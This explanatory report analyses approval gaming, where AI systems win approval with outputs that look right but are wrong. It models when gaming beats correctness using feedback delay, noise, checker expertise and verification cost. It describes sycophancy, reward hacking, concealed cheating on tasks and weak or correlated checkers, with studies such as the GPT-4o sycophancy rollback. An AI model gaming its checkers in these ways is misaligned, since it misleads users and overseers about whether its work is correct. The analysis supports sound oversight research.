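# Ranking domains by feedback delay, noise and verification cost to predict where AI games approval

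## What is approval gaming, and why might it depend on the domain?

Developers train AI systems, and customers choose between them, largely based on whether people approve of the output. How reliably approval indicates quality depends on the task. If someone asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers, a test suite (a set of inputs with known answers) can check it in a few seconds, and a function that doesn't sort will almost always fail. If the same person asks for a ten-year pension plan that covers how much to save, which funds to hold and when to move into bonds, an adviser can read the plan and approve of it in half an hour, but nobody can score it for years. Even after ten years, the result may reflect a market crash or boom rather than the quality of the plan.

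Approval gaming means winning approval by making an output look right instead of making it right. A system rewarded for approval has more or less one way to earn it with the sorting function, which is to make the function sort. With the pension plan, it can also use confident prose or agree with what the client already hoped. The two tasks belong to different domains. A domain is a group of tasks that share the same kind of outcome and the same kind of checker, such as contract review or bug fixing. Any ranking of domains rests on the suspicion that some leave much more room for gaming than others.

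### How approval becomes a training signal

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to summaries of Reddit posts, described three steps. The researchers showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they adjusted the summarising model so that its summaries scored higher on the reward model. They could repeat the cycle with the improved system.

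The reward model assigns each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The difference between two such numbers stands for the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

This formula has no term for truth, which affects the result only to the extent that the people making the comparisons noticed it. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives two practical reasons for the design: human feedback is expensive, so developers want a model that imitates it, and comparisons handle people's inconsistency better than scores do.

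*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities. The first is correctness, which usually takes experts with no time limit to judge and so costs too much to use in large-scale training. The second is the rating a person gives in limited time, when they overlook subtle errors and tend to approve of assertive or long answers. The third is the training reward, which imitates those ratings and inherits their faults.

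So there are two gaps, one between the reward model's scores and human preferences, and another between what people prefer and what is correct. Much of the technical work concerns the first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the reward model's score can keep rising while true quality falls, because training pushes the system towards outputs on which the reward model is inaccurate. "True quality" here means how well the outputs match human preferences, so a perfect reward model would close the first gap without changing the second.

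Approval can also select outputs without paid raters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after training it with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the user data, found that it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days after launch. The company thinks that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to launch it.

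Customers' choice of product works similarly but more slowly. A firm that switches AI assistants because its staff prefer the new one's reports is expressing a preference, roughly as a rater does by clicking on the better answer. The website Chatbot Arena is somewhere between the two. Its users type a prompt, see the outputs of two models and vote for the better one. Developers use the votes to compare commercial models, and Wen and colleagues used them to train a reward model.

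AI judges and written grading rubrics are often used together. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as an explicit set of criteria that breaks a judgement of quality into separately checkable standards. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. *RubricHub* (2026) explains that developers can reward code for passing unit tests, or a mathematical solution for reaching the right answer, only where the task has a clear ground truth. Rubrics let them reward responses to tasks without one. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), an AI judge graded responses against an average of about seven expert-written criteria per prompt, and the grades served as the reward. The judging cost about $12 for the whole training run.

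A grader might use a rubric to check whether the pension plan states its assumptions about fees and returns. This check is useful, but a plan can pass it with assumptions that are badly wrong.

### Error, flattery and deception

Approval gaming requires no intent to deceive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that falsely tells a user that a certain supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for three different reasons. It may lack accurate information and have produced something plausible. It may have had access to mixed or negative evidence but agreed with the user anyway because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

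An output is approval gaming if training or selection has favoured it for how it looks to a checker. A false statement is an honest error if the model lacked the information and nothing had rewarded the statement for its persuasiveness. Honest errors can also win approval by luck.

The supplement claim made to please the user is flattery, or sycophancy, a term that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) use in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes sycophancy as widespread in current models and a likely default result of training on preferences. Flattery in the everyday sense, telling a particular person what they want to hear, is one technique of approval gaming, though it need not be gaming if the answer is right and merely comes with praise.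 Plenty of gaming involves no flattery, as when a program wins approval by handling the inputs people usually try but breaks on the rest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) makes the related point that exploiting a reward can leave a model indifferent to truth, and lists sycophancy, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims among the results.

Deliberate deception also requires intent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard view in philosophy, which is that to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, so misleading someone by accident is not deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) applies a similar standard to AI and illustrates it with a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the machine trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits to the trade. A quarter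 of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but nothing in the machine picks the false report for its effect on anyone.

Approval gaming falls between the coins and the liar. The training process selects outputs for their effect on the checker, whether or not the trained system represents the checker or the truth. A system that set out to fool its checkers would also be gaming approval, but with intent. Intent may matter less for forecasting than it seems, since a weak check lets a wrong output through whatever produced it, but it matters a good deal for the remedy. Shi and colleagues argue that better training signals can correct misleading behaviour that arose as a side effect of training, while strategic deception calls for constraints on the system's objectives and on what it knows about its situation.

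### Counting false approvals

One output on its own rarely reveals whether it is an honest error or a product of gaming. The evidence has to come from rates. Take 100 outputs that a checker has approved or rejected, and put each of them through the best check available, whatever it costs, waiting for the eventual outcome if need be. Correctness means the verdict of that best check. With invented numbers, the result might be:

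| | Right | Wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Rejected | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker approves: 12 out of 30, or 40%. (The share of approved outputs that are wrong is a different number, 12 out of 75, or 16%.)

Now suppose the developer trains harder on approval. The system gets no better at the task, so 70 outputs in 100 are still right, but the wrong ones become more convincing and the checker passes 20 of the 30. Approvals rise from 75 to 83, and the false approval rate rises from 40% to 67%. Approvals would also have reached 83 if the system had improved enough to get 86 outputs right and the checker had still passed 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. A developer who sees only the number of approvals can't tell which happened.

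Wen and colleagues measured this rate (under its statistical name, the false positive rate) before and after RLHF, and found that it rose. They compared the two versions of each model only on questions that both got wrong. Otherwise the rate could rise just because one version had fixed its obvious mistakes, leaving wrong answers that were always harder to catch. AI judges, like people, seem to err toward approval. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), approvals of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 setups examined. That share also depends on how many wrong answers the judges saw, so it does not give the false approval rate directly.

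Wen and colleagues could fill in the table's columns because they chose reading questions that several people had settled without time limits, and programming problems that came with an average of 34 tests each. Nobody can fill in those columns for ten-year pension plans written this year. The false approval rate is hardest to measure in the domains where we would most like to know it, which is the main reason to look for properties of a domain that could serve as proxies for it.

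### Four properties of a domain

Feedback delay is the time from delivering an output to the outcome that shows whether it was right. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) contrast a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, whose success takes years to judge. They call such slow domains "dangerously easy to fake". Developers can't wait years to reward a model in training, and customers seldom wait that long before paying. People therefore approve outputs on other grounds, such as a quarterly figure or a persuasive argument, and a wrong output can win approval by doing well on those.

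Outcome noise is variation in outcomes that the quality of the output does not explain. It makes wrong outputs hard to identify even after the delay is over. When the pension plan disappoints, its author can blame the market, and may be right. This noise is random, but feedback can also mislead systematically. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician who diagnosed early typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The forecasts always came true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth and colleagues point out that collecting more cases might not help with this kind of error.

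Checker expertise is the training and experience a person needs to tell a right output from a wrong one. Where a domain requires a lot of it, most available checkers will not have enough and will judge by fluency and confidence instead. Delay and noise also affect how much expertise checkers can develop. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that expertise grows out of immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can supply only if the task is predictable. A domain with slow, noisy outcomes may therefore have few real experts, even if many people have the title. Checkers also can't easily tell whether their own expertise is real. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how Kahneman, as a young army psychologist, assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training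 school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he still felt that he knew after learning this.

Verification cost is the time and money needed to check one output to a stated standard. When a check takes more time or money than people have, they shorten it, check only a sample, or skip it, and wrong outputs pass unexamined. Even cheap checks vary widely in price. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgement on a reading question, while all the judging in the *Autorubric* training run cost $12, the price of four such judgements.

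Catalini and colleagues combine most of these properties in a single formula. Their cost of verification is the expert's wage multiplied by the feedback delay and divided by the expert's stock of experience. They reason that whoever signs off on a slow task stays liable until the outcome is known. The formula shows how these factors interact, and it implies, perhaps unexpectedly, that better experts make checking more expensive if their wages rise faster than their experience. But it has no term for noise, and it counts time spent waiting as if it were time spent working. A pension plan takes half an hour to read and ten years to prove wrong, and those two facts call for different remedies. For a ranking, it seems better to measure the properties separately and combine them afterwards, if at all.

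### The forecasting question

Can these four properties, measured in advance, predict which domains will show approval gaming first as optimisation pressure grows? Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes outputs towards whatever earns reward. Approval gaming begins at the crossover, the point where a persuasive wrong output starts to earn a higher net reward than a correct one. The crossover depends on the chance of exposure and the penalty for being caught, as well as on the check itself.

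Approval gaming could emerge in sorting functions as early as in pension plans, even though sorting functions are easier to check. Developers can train hardest where rewards are easy to compute automatically, as in code and mathematics, and strong training pressure on a slightly flawed check could do more damage than weak pressure on a very unreliable one. In Wen and colleagues' study, some of the programs the model wrote after training were partly wrong but still passed every test that the human evaluators had written.

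A good forecast would be useful mainly because expert attention is scarce. Catalini and colleagues expect that as AI output grows, people will check less of it in full and will have to sample. They also expect expert checkers to go where failure costs the deployer money through liability or regulation, as in healthcare and finance. This is sensible for each firm, but it leaves little checking for domains where harm is diffuse or arrives late, and these may well be the ones where wrong answers pass most easily. An AI developer with a thousand hours of specialist time, or a regulator deciding which professions' AI tools to audit, currently has little beyond intuition for choosing between tax advice, radiology reports and bug fixes. Even a rough ranking would help if it did better than asking people in each field how hard their work is to check.

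## When does a persuasive wrong answer pay better than a correct one?

The toy model below illustrates the argument and locates the crossover with a few lines of algebra. It does not come from a published source, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a system can answer a request with either a correct output or a wrong one that looks right. Approval earns a reward of b. The correct output takes k more effort to produce, measured in the same units as b. The checker approves a correct output with probability a_c and a persuasive wrong one with probability a_w, so a_w is the false approval rate for persuasive wrong outputs. The detection probability d is the chance that an approved error is discovered before the reward becomes final, in which case the system loses the reward.

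On average the correct output earns b·a_c − k, and the wrong one earns b·a_w(1 − d). So the wrong one pays better when

b·a_w(1 − d) > b·a_c − k

Solving for d gives a threshold:

d* = 1 − (a_c − k/b) / a_w

Gaming gives a higher average net reward than being correct as long as the detection probability stays below d*. Suppose the checker approves 90% of correct outputs and 80% of persuasive wrong ones, and approval earns a reward of 10. If being correct takes extra effort equivalent to 2 units of reward, the correct output nets 7 on average, and the wrong one nets 8 if it is never exposed. The threshold is then 0.125, so exposing one error in eight removes the advantage. If the extra effort is 5, the correct output nets only 4 and the threshold rises to 0.5. If it is 1, the threshold is zero because the correct output's higher approval rate just offsets the effort.

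More generally, gaming can't beat answering correctly unless k/b exceeds a_c − a_w. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that an AI checker marking MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those rates, the effort of being correct (k) would have to exceed about half the reward (b) before a wrong answer was the better choice. But training against that checker would tend to select the wrong answers that get past it, so a_w for a trained system could be much higher than 0.336.

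For a firm, k is computing time or staff hours, while for a model in training it stands for things like a deduction for long answers or the reward lost when honest attempts fail. Nobody has to do this calculation, because training strengthens whatever behavior gets more reward on average.

The model also assumes that outputs are either right or wrong, when most are partly both. Wang and Huang (2026) address this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* by adapting the economists Holmström and Milgrom's model of employees with several duties. In their version, effort shifts away from any aspect of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover. A pension plan evaluated only on its tables and fees would have clear tables and correct fees, with the errors concentrated in the assumed returns.

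### Adding a penalty

So far, a system whose error is exposed loses only the reward. If it also receives a penalty F when someone exposes an output that had won approval, the wrong output earns a_w(b(1 − d) − F·d), and the threshold is multiplied by b/(b + F). With F at 10 and k at 5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

This is the logic of Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, the original economic treatment of deterrence. Expected punishment there is roughly the chance of conviction times the sentence, so a small fine that almost everyone pays can deter about as well as a large one that few people pay. But when detection is rare, the penalty has to be very large. At k = 5 and a detection probability of 1%, it would have to be 49 times the reward.

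The incentive to mislead is stronger when the system can't produce a correct output at all, because the honest alternative is to admit this and receive no reward. Without a penalty, the persuasive wrong output has a higher expected reward unless detection is certain. With a penalty, it has a higher expected reward only when the probability of detection is below b/(b + F). Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar result in a fuller model of reinforcement learning, where a system can work honestly, cheat openly, conceal its cheating or report that a task is impossible. Penalising detected cheating can restore honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On impossible tasks, if cheating and concealment take little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealed cheating. Rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible can help.

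Exam scoring is a simpler case because the marker catches every error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess over "I don't know", and proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a 50% threshold, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The original paper gives 2 for 75%, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3.

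Outside exams, penalties can also hit correct outputs. After a market crash, a sound pension plan looks a lot like a bad one. Suppose the client wrongly blames one approved correct plan in five, and the adviser loses the reward and pays the penalty as if the plan had been wrong. With k at 5 and F at 10, the correct plan earns 0.4 on average instead of 4, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.475, almost its level before the penalty was introduced. Hochberg finds the same weakness where concealed cheating is already advantageous, since a fine can remove it only if the monitor flags that cheating more often than it flags honest behaviour.

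### Three things have to happen

An error comes to light only if a check or an outcome arrives in time, someone looks at it, and that person recognises the error. So the detection probability is a product:

d = P(arrives in time) × P(someone looks, once it has arrived) × P(they recognise the error, once they look)

A wrong answer is detected only if the verdict arrives in time, the client looks at it, and the error can be told apart from noise. For a bug fix, invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5 for these three conditions multiply to a detection probability of 0.3. For a pension plan, invented probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.01. Persuading every client to look would only raise the pension figure to 0.02, because the verdict nearly always comes too late.

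Feedback delay affects the first factor, but its effect depends on when the reward becomes final. A ten-year delay would do no harm here if advisers waited ten years for their fee. Legal liability has a similar effect because it lets a client recover money long after paying. An early check can also substitute for the outcome. For example, an actuary could test the plan against past crashes within a week.

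Whether anyone commissions that test depends largely on verification cost, which affects the second factor. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system and check the result, or pass it on unchecked. Checking takes effort and catches only some errors. In the model, an arbitrarily small difference in checking ability can switch a worker from one of these options to another, and better AI can lead some workers to check less. The workers are responding to their own incentives, which differ from their employer's, rather than being lazy or overconfident.

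Checker expertise affects a_c and a_w at the moment of approval, then affects the third factor later. If the same sort of person, or the same AI model, does both checks, the errors that survive approval are the ones that kind of checker tends to miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses AI checkers in sequence and treats those with shared blind spots as less than fully independent. Two independent checkers who each pass 80% of persuasive errors would together pass 64%, but they would pass 80% if their blind spots were identical, because the second would catch nothing the first had missed.

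Outcome noise also affects the third factor, because a bad result that could be bad luck doesn't identify an error. It also causes the wrongful blame in the penalty example. Noise therefore hurts honest producers in both ways, and a ranking that leaves it out will probably make penalties look more useful than they are.

### Capability moves the threshold both ways

A more capable system can write more convincing wrong answers, which raises a_w. It may also find correct answers with less effort, which lowers k. These effects move the threshold in opposite directions, and their balance may differ between domains.

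The table gives one invented case, again with a reward of 10, a 90% approval rate for correct outputs and no penalty. The pension plan is routine and the standard advice is easy to find, so being correct takes little effort.

| | d | k | a_w | d* | Which output pays better? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix, weaker system | 0.30 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | Wrong |
| Pension plan, weaker system | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | Correct |
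| Bug fix, stronger system | 0.30 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | Correct |
| Pension plan, stronger system | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | Wrong |

Errors in the bug fix are thirty times as likely to be discovered as errors in the other task, yet the weaker system has more to gain from gaming the bug fix, because producing a correct one takes it a lot of effort. For the stronger system, the order is reversed. Ranking the two domains by checkability alone would therefore predict the order correctly only for the stronger system.

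Decent evidence supports the rise in a_w, at least with AI checkers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 AI checkers on answers from 15 models of differing ability. The answering model's ability strongly affected how well the checkers caught wrong answers. Weaker models' errors were easier to reject, partly because these models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. The checkers also accepted more of the correct answers from stronger models, so a_c rose as well.

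It is less clear whether more capable systems game more overall. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 language models a set of research tasks without asking them to cheat. Across the models, the correlation between gaming and general capability was 0.11 on one benchmark and −0.41 on another. The type of task mattered much more. The models gamed 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrow coding tasks. The researchers interpret this gap with a rule much like the one above, in which gaming is worthwhile when its reward, minus a weight times the chance of detection, exceeds the honest reward. An exploit in a narrow coding task has to appear in the code, where a reviewer can find it. They call the rule stylised and did not fit it to the data, so the gap is consistent with this kind of rule but doesn't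 really test it. Differences in training between domains could produce a similar gap.

### The four zones of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini and colleagues ask a neighbouring question: when will firms put AI to work on tasks that they can't afford to check? Their answer compares two costs for each task. The first is the cost of verification already described in words:

c_H = w(S) × t / S

where S is the expert's experience, w(S) is the wage that such an expert commands and t is the feedback delay. The cost of automation, c_A, rises with the complexity of the task and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate.

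A task is worth automating if c_A is below the human wage, and affordable to verify if c_H is below a verification budget B, the most anyone will pay for safety on that task. Tougher liability rules raise B because they make failures cost the deployer more. These two cut-offs divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
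| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose AI can do 50 out of 100 tasks cheaply. People can afford to check 30 of those 50, plus another 20 that AI can't yet do cheaply. The verifiable share is 30%, and the 20 tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to check are in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues also define a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Here the gap is zero, 50 minus 50, despite the 20 unchecked tasks. They acknowledge this, and say that the risk comes from tasks that are automated but unverified, whatever the gap.

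Tasks move between zones over time. As computing gets cheaper, they leave the bottom row, moving from the artisan zone into the safe zone and from the tacit zone into runaway risk. Meanwhile, automation removes the routine work through which juniors became experts, so experience declines, verification costs rise and tasks move to the right. Among the tasks that are too expensive to check, the ones that are cheapest to automate reach the runaway risk zone first. Feedback delay alone therefore doesn't determine the order, even in a theory built around verification.

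Firms could also use AI checkers, which get cheaper as the price of computing falls. Many tasks would then appear safe, but Catalini and colleagues consider this false confidence, because a checker built like the system it checks is likely to accept the same plausible errors.

The runaway risk zone mostly describes the second factor in the detection probability, whether someone looks. If nobody looks, gaming is possible, but the task hasn't necessarily reached the crossover where gaming earns more than a correct answer. With the weaker system, the routine pension plan had almost no chance of exposure, and the correct version still earned slightly more. Gaming can also occur in the safe zone, because a firm can easily afford a check that passes 80% of persuasive errors. Nothing in the verification cost corresponds to A_w. The zones probably show where errors would go unexamined better than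 they predict where gaming begins.

### Problems with the cost formula

At $100 an hour, reading a pension plan for half an hour costs $50. Counting a ten-year wait as working time, at 2,000 hours a year, raises that to about $2 million before dividing by experience. Long liability does have a cost, but it doesn't take up an adviser's time the way reading does, so one adviser can be liable for 500 plans at once. An insurer would price that liability from the chance and size of a loss, with little regard to the adviser's hourly wage.

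Feedback delays run from milliseconds to decades, while expert wages might differ by a factor of ten or so, so delay almost completely determines the order the formula produces. A colleague could redo a tax calculation in twenty minutes, but the authorities might not audit it for three years. If the checkers are equally paid and equally experienced, the formula makes the calculation about 36 times as expensive to verify as a sales forecast that takes two days to review and proves right or wrong within a month. Catalini and colleagues recognise that some work, such as mathematical proofs, is much easier to check than to produce. The formula can cover these cases if t means the time until any reliable check is complete. But then t no longer measures how long the outcome takes, and someone has to find out separately what the quick check costs.

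The lack of a noise term also distorts the ranking. A rust-proof coating and a pension plan might both take ten years to evaluate, and with similar experts the formula gives them the same verification cost. After ten years, though, the coated metal has either rusted or not, while the plan's result still mixes the adviser's judgement with luck in the market. Catalini and colleagues write that verification may be impossible at any budget where uncertainty is deep enough, but their measure of complexity enters only the cost of automation, so the verification formula doesn't account for this.

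The model is also theoretical rather than estimated. Catalini and colleagues describe its core as a reduced-form skeleton and take the wage and the verification budget as given. But the wage may itself change with verification spending. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divide their effort between useful work and raising a proxy score, for example by passing an evaluation without solving the problem. When all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit of the extra checks. Pinter lacked measured values for the model and asked leading AI models to suggest plausible ones.

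## How long do outcomes take to arrive, and how noisy are they?

The cost formula of Catalini and colleagues gives each task a single delay, but most work gets several verdicts, which can arrive years apart. Suppose a programmer submits a bug fix for networking software. The compiler accepts the code in seconds, the tests pass within minutes, and a colleague approves it by the end of the day. Users complain within a week if the fix breaks something obvious, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

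A developer can train an AI system on early signals but not on the final one, which shows whether the output was right. So it helps to record both the time to the first signal that earns a reward and the time to the final signal for each domain. These two delays are almost equal for a sorting function but differ by years for a pension plan.

### Measured delays

Several kinds of records show when an error was made and when it was discovered. Software has some of the best, because version control systems store the date of every change. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 security flaws in 11 open-source projects. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) traced 125,183 bugs of all kinds in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

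*Analysis of Inadequacies in Hospital Care through Medical Liability Litigation* covers claims over medical errors at a university hospital in Rome. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examines American payments for errors such as leaving an instrument inside a patient or operating on the wrong body part. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, describes 2,402 cases of workplace fraud that fraud examiners investigated.

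| Errors | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median | Slowest cases | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security flaws in open-source code | Flaw enters the code | Fix | 35 months | 6% over 11 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| Linux kernel bugs of all kinds | Bug enters the code | Fix | 8 months | 13.5% over 5 years | Qu |
| Hospital care in Rome | Event | Complaint | 18 months | 2% over 7 years | *Analysis of Inadequacies in Hospital Care through Medical Liability Litigation* |
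| Surgical "never events" in the US | Act or omission | Report of a payment | 3 years | 10% took 7 years or more | Bettis and colleagues |
| Workplace fraud | Fraud begins | Detection | 12 months | 5% over 5 years | ACFE |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they measure delays to different events. A complaint is only an accusation, and in *Medical liability claims in gynaecologic care*, a study of 382 Dutch claims, 49% ended with a rejection of liability. Waiting for a resolution also takes longer. *On Average, Physicians Spend Nearly 11 Percent of Their 40-Year Careers* (Seabury, Chandra and colleagues, 2013) analysed claims against American physicians. According to a summary in ECRI's *Average Duration of Malpractice Claims, Common Contributing Factors* (2013), the average claim arrived 22.8 months after the incident and took another 20.3 months to resolve, which roughly doubled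 the delay.

Delays also vary a lot within a single domain. In the Dutch study, the median time from incident to claim was 498 days for surgery and 636 days for diagnosis. Among the open-source projects, the median lifetime of a flaw ranged from 585 days in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, to 3,236 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in how long types of flaw lasted within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Some types seemed to last longer across all 11 projects because they were more common in projects where flaws generally lasted longer. A ranking of domains could go wrong in the same way if, for example, tax work looked slow only because slow-moving firms do most of it. Qu did find differences between types of kernel bug. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two processes happen to interleave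 in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average, against 2.2 for attempts to use a missing object. The two results may not conflict, because the studies mostly cover different errors. Qu sorted bugs by keywords in developers' messages, and only 158 of those bugs had an official vulnerability number.

Much of the delay comes from institutions rather than from the work itself. A sponge left in someone's abdomen is clearly an error once a scan reveals it, so symptoms, lawyers and negotiation presumably account for most of the three years before a payment report. *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* compares two sets of records from another Rome hospital, where staff filed internal incident reports within about a month of the event but patients' claims could arrive years later.

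How long a fraud lasts also depends on who is looking for it. According to ACFE, the median fraud lasted 6 months when surveillance or monitoring caught it and 24 months when it came to light through the police. Part of that gap may exist because surveillance is good at catching simpler schemes. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and those by owners and executives 23, perhaps because fewer people check an executive. Fraud may be the closest human analogue to outputs optimised against a checker, since the fraudster tried to conceal the scheme in 89% of cases.

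Some outcomes in legal and building work also arrive late, though the evidence is thinner. The American Bar Association's study of legal malpractice claims from 2012 to 2015 tracks the time from an alleged error to the closing of the claim. ABA Journal's *ABA study suggests legal malpractice insurers are settling sooner* reports that insurers may be settling earlier to avoid rising costs. If so, the time to closing would shrink even though lawyers' mistakes were coming to light no sooner. In construction, legal liability periods give a rough idea of how long defects can go unnoticed. French builders are liable for serious defects for ten years after handover. In England, the Building Safety Act 2022 gave people up to 30 years to sue over unfit homes completed before it took effect. These are outer limits, and the typical defect probably appears much earlier.

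Feedback can take years to arrive even when checking takes little work. One of Qu's bugs, a memory leak in the kernel's networking code, went unfixed for 19 years. The developer who fixed it could reproduce the failure in about 20 minutes by running one test in a loop.

### Errors nobody has found yet

Every median in the table covers only errors that somebody eventually found, so it understates the delay. For example, Steen, Casadevall and Fang, in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013), found that journals took about 33 months on average to retract a paper. The average was about 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and about 24 for later papers. Journals may have become quicker, but the later average also leaves out slow retractions that had not happened yet. A 2010 paper that took eight years to retract could not appear in a study published in 2013.

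Qu's kernel data show the effect more clearly. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 lasted only 0.8. Qu warns that a 2022 bug has had no chance to last ten years, and suggests comparing the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. This comparison is fairer but still makes recent years look better than they were, because the total leaves out 2022 bugs that haven't been found yet. The 0% also looks like an artefact, because Qu counted only fixes with a tag naming the change that caused the bug, and kernel developers adopted that tag only around 2013. Quick fixes to 2010 bugs would therefore be missing from the data.

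Sorting bugs by the year of discovery creates the opposite distortion. When Qu looked only at fixes made in 2025, the mean lifetime was 2.8 years instead of 2.1, because developers were working through a backlog of very old bugs. A new detection tool can therefore lengthen the measured delay at first by finding old bugs that everyone had missed. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected this pattern when developers began using fuzzers, which test programs with large numbers of unusual inputs, but they saw no clear effect in Linux.

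An observation is right-censored if the event of interest had not happened by the end of the study. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) applies this definition to software vulnerabilities. Survival analysis uses these cases instead of discarding them, so an error still hidden after four years counts as one that stayed hidden for at least four years.

The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, use it for kernel vulnerabilities:

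S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_k / n_k), over all discovery times t_k up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of errors still hidden at time t, d_k is the number discovered at time t_k, and n_k is the number still hidden and under observation just before t_k. Suppose an auditor plants ten errors in a firm's tax files at various dates. Staff find five of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years. When the study ends, two of the others have been in the files for 2 years and three for 5 years.

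| Years since planting | Hidden and under observation | Found | Share still hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 × 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 × 7/8 = 0.70 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 × 4/5 = 0.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.56 × 3/4 = 0.42 |

The median delay for the five errors that staff found is 2 years. A better estimate of the median for all ten errors is 4 years, when the survival curve first falls to half or below. The method assumes that errors whose observation ended early had the same chance of being found later as the rest.

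Ignoring censored cases can also hide what makes errors last. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studied how long lines of code survive. Developers had removed only a quarter of the lines in its sample. A regression on the removed lines alone found one significant predictor of a line's lifetime. A survival model of all the lines found six, and for three of them the regression's estimates had the wrong sign, though these estimates were not significant. Someone who ranks domains by delay using only errors already found could be similarly misled about what causes delay.

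Some survival curves never fall to half, so they have no median. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found this for exceptions that people add to security detection rules to suppress false alarms, and it reported the share still in place at fixed times instead. Fixed times also suit the forecasting question better, because the first factor in the detection probability is the chance that a verdict arrives before the reward becomes final. That chance is 1 − S(t) at the settlement date, so the median matters only if rewards happen to settle at the median time.

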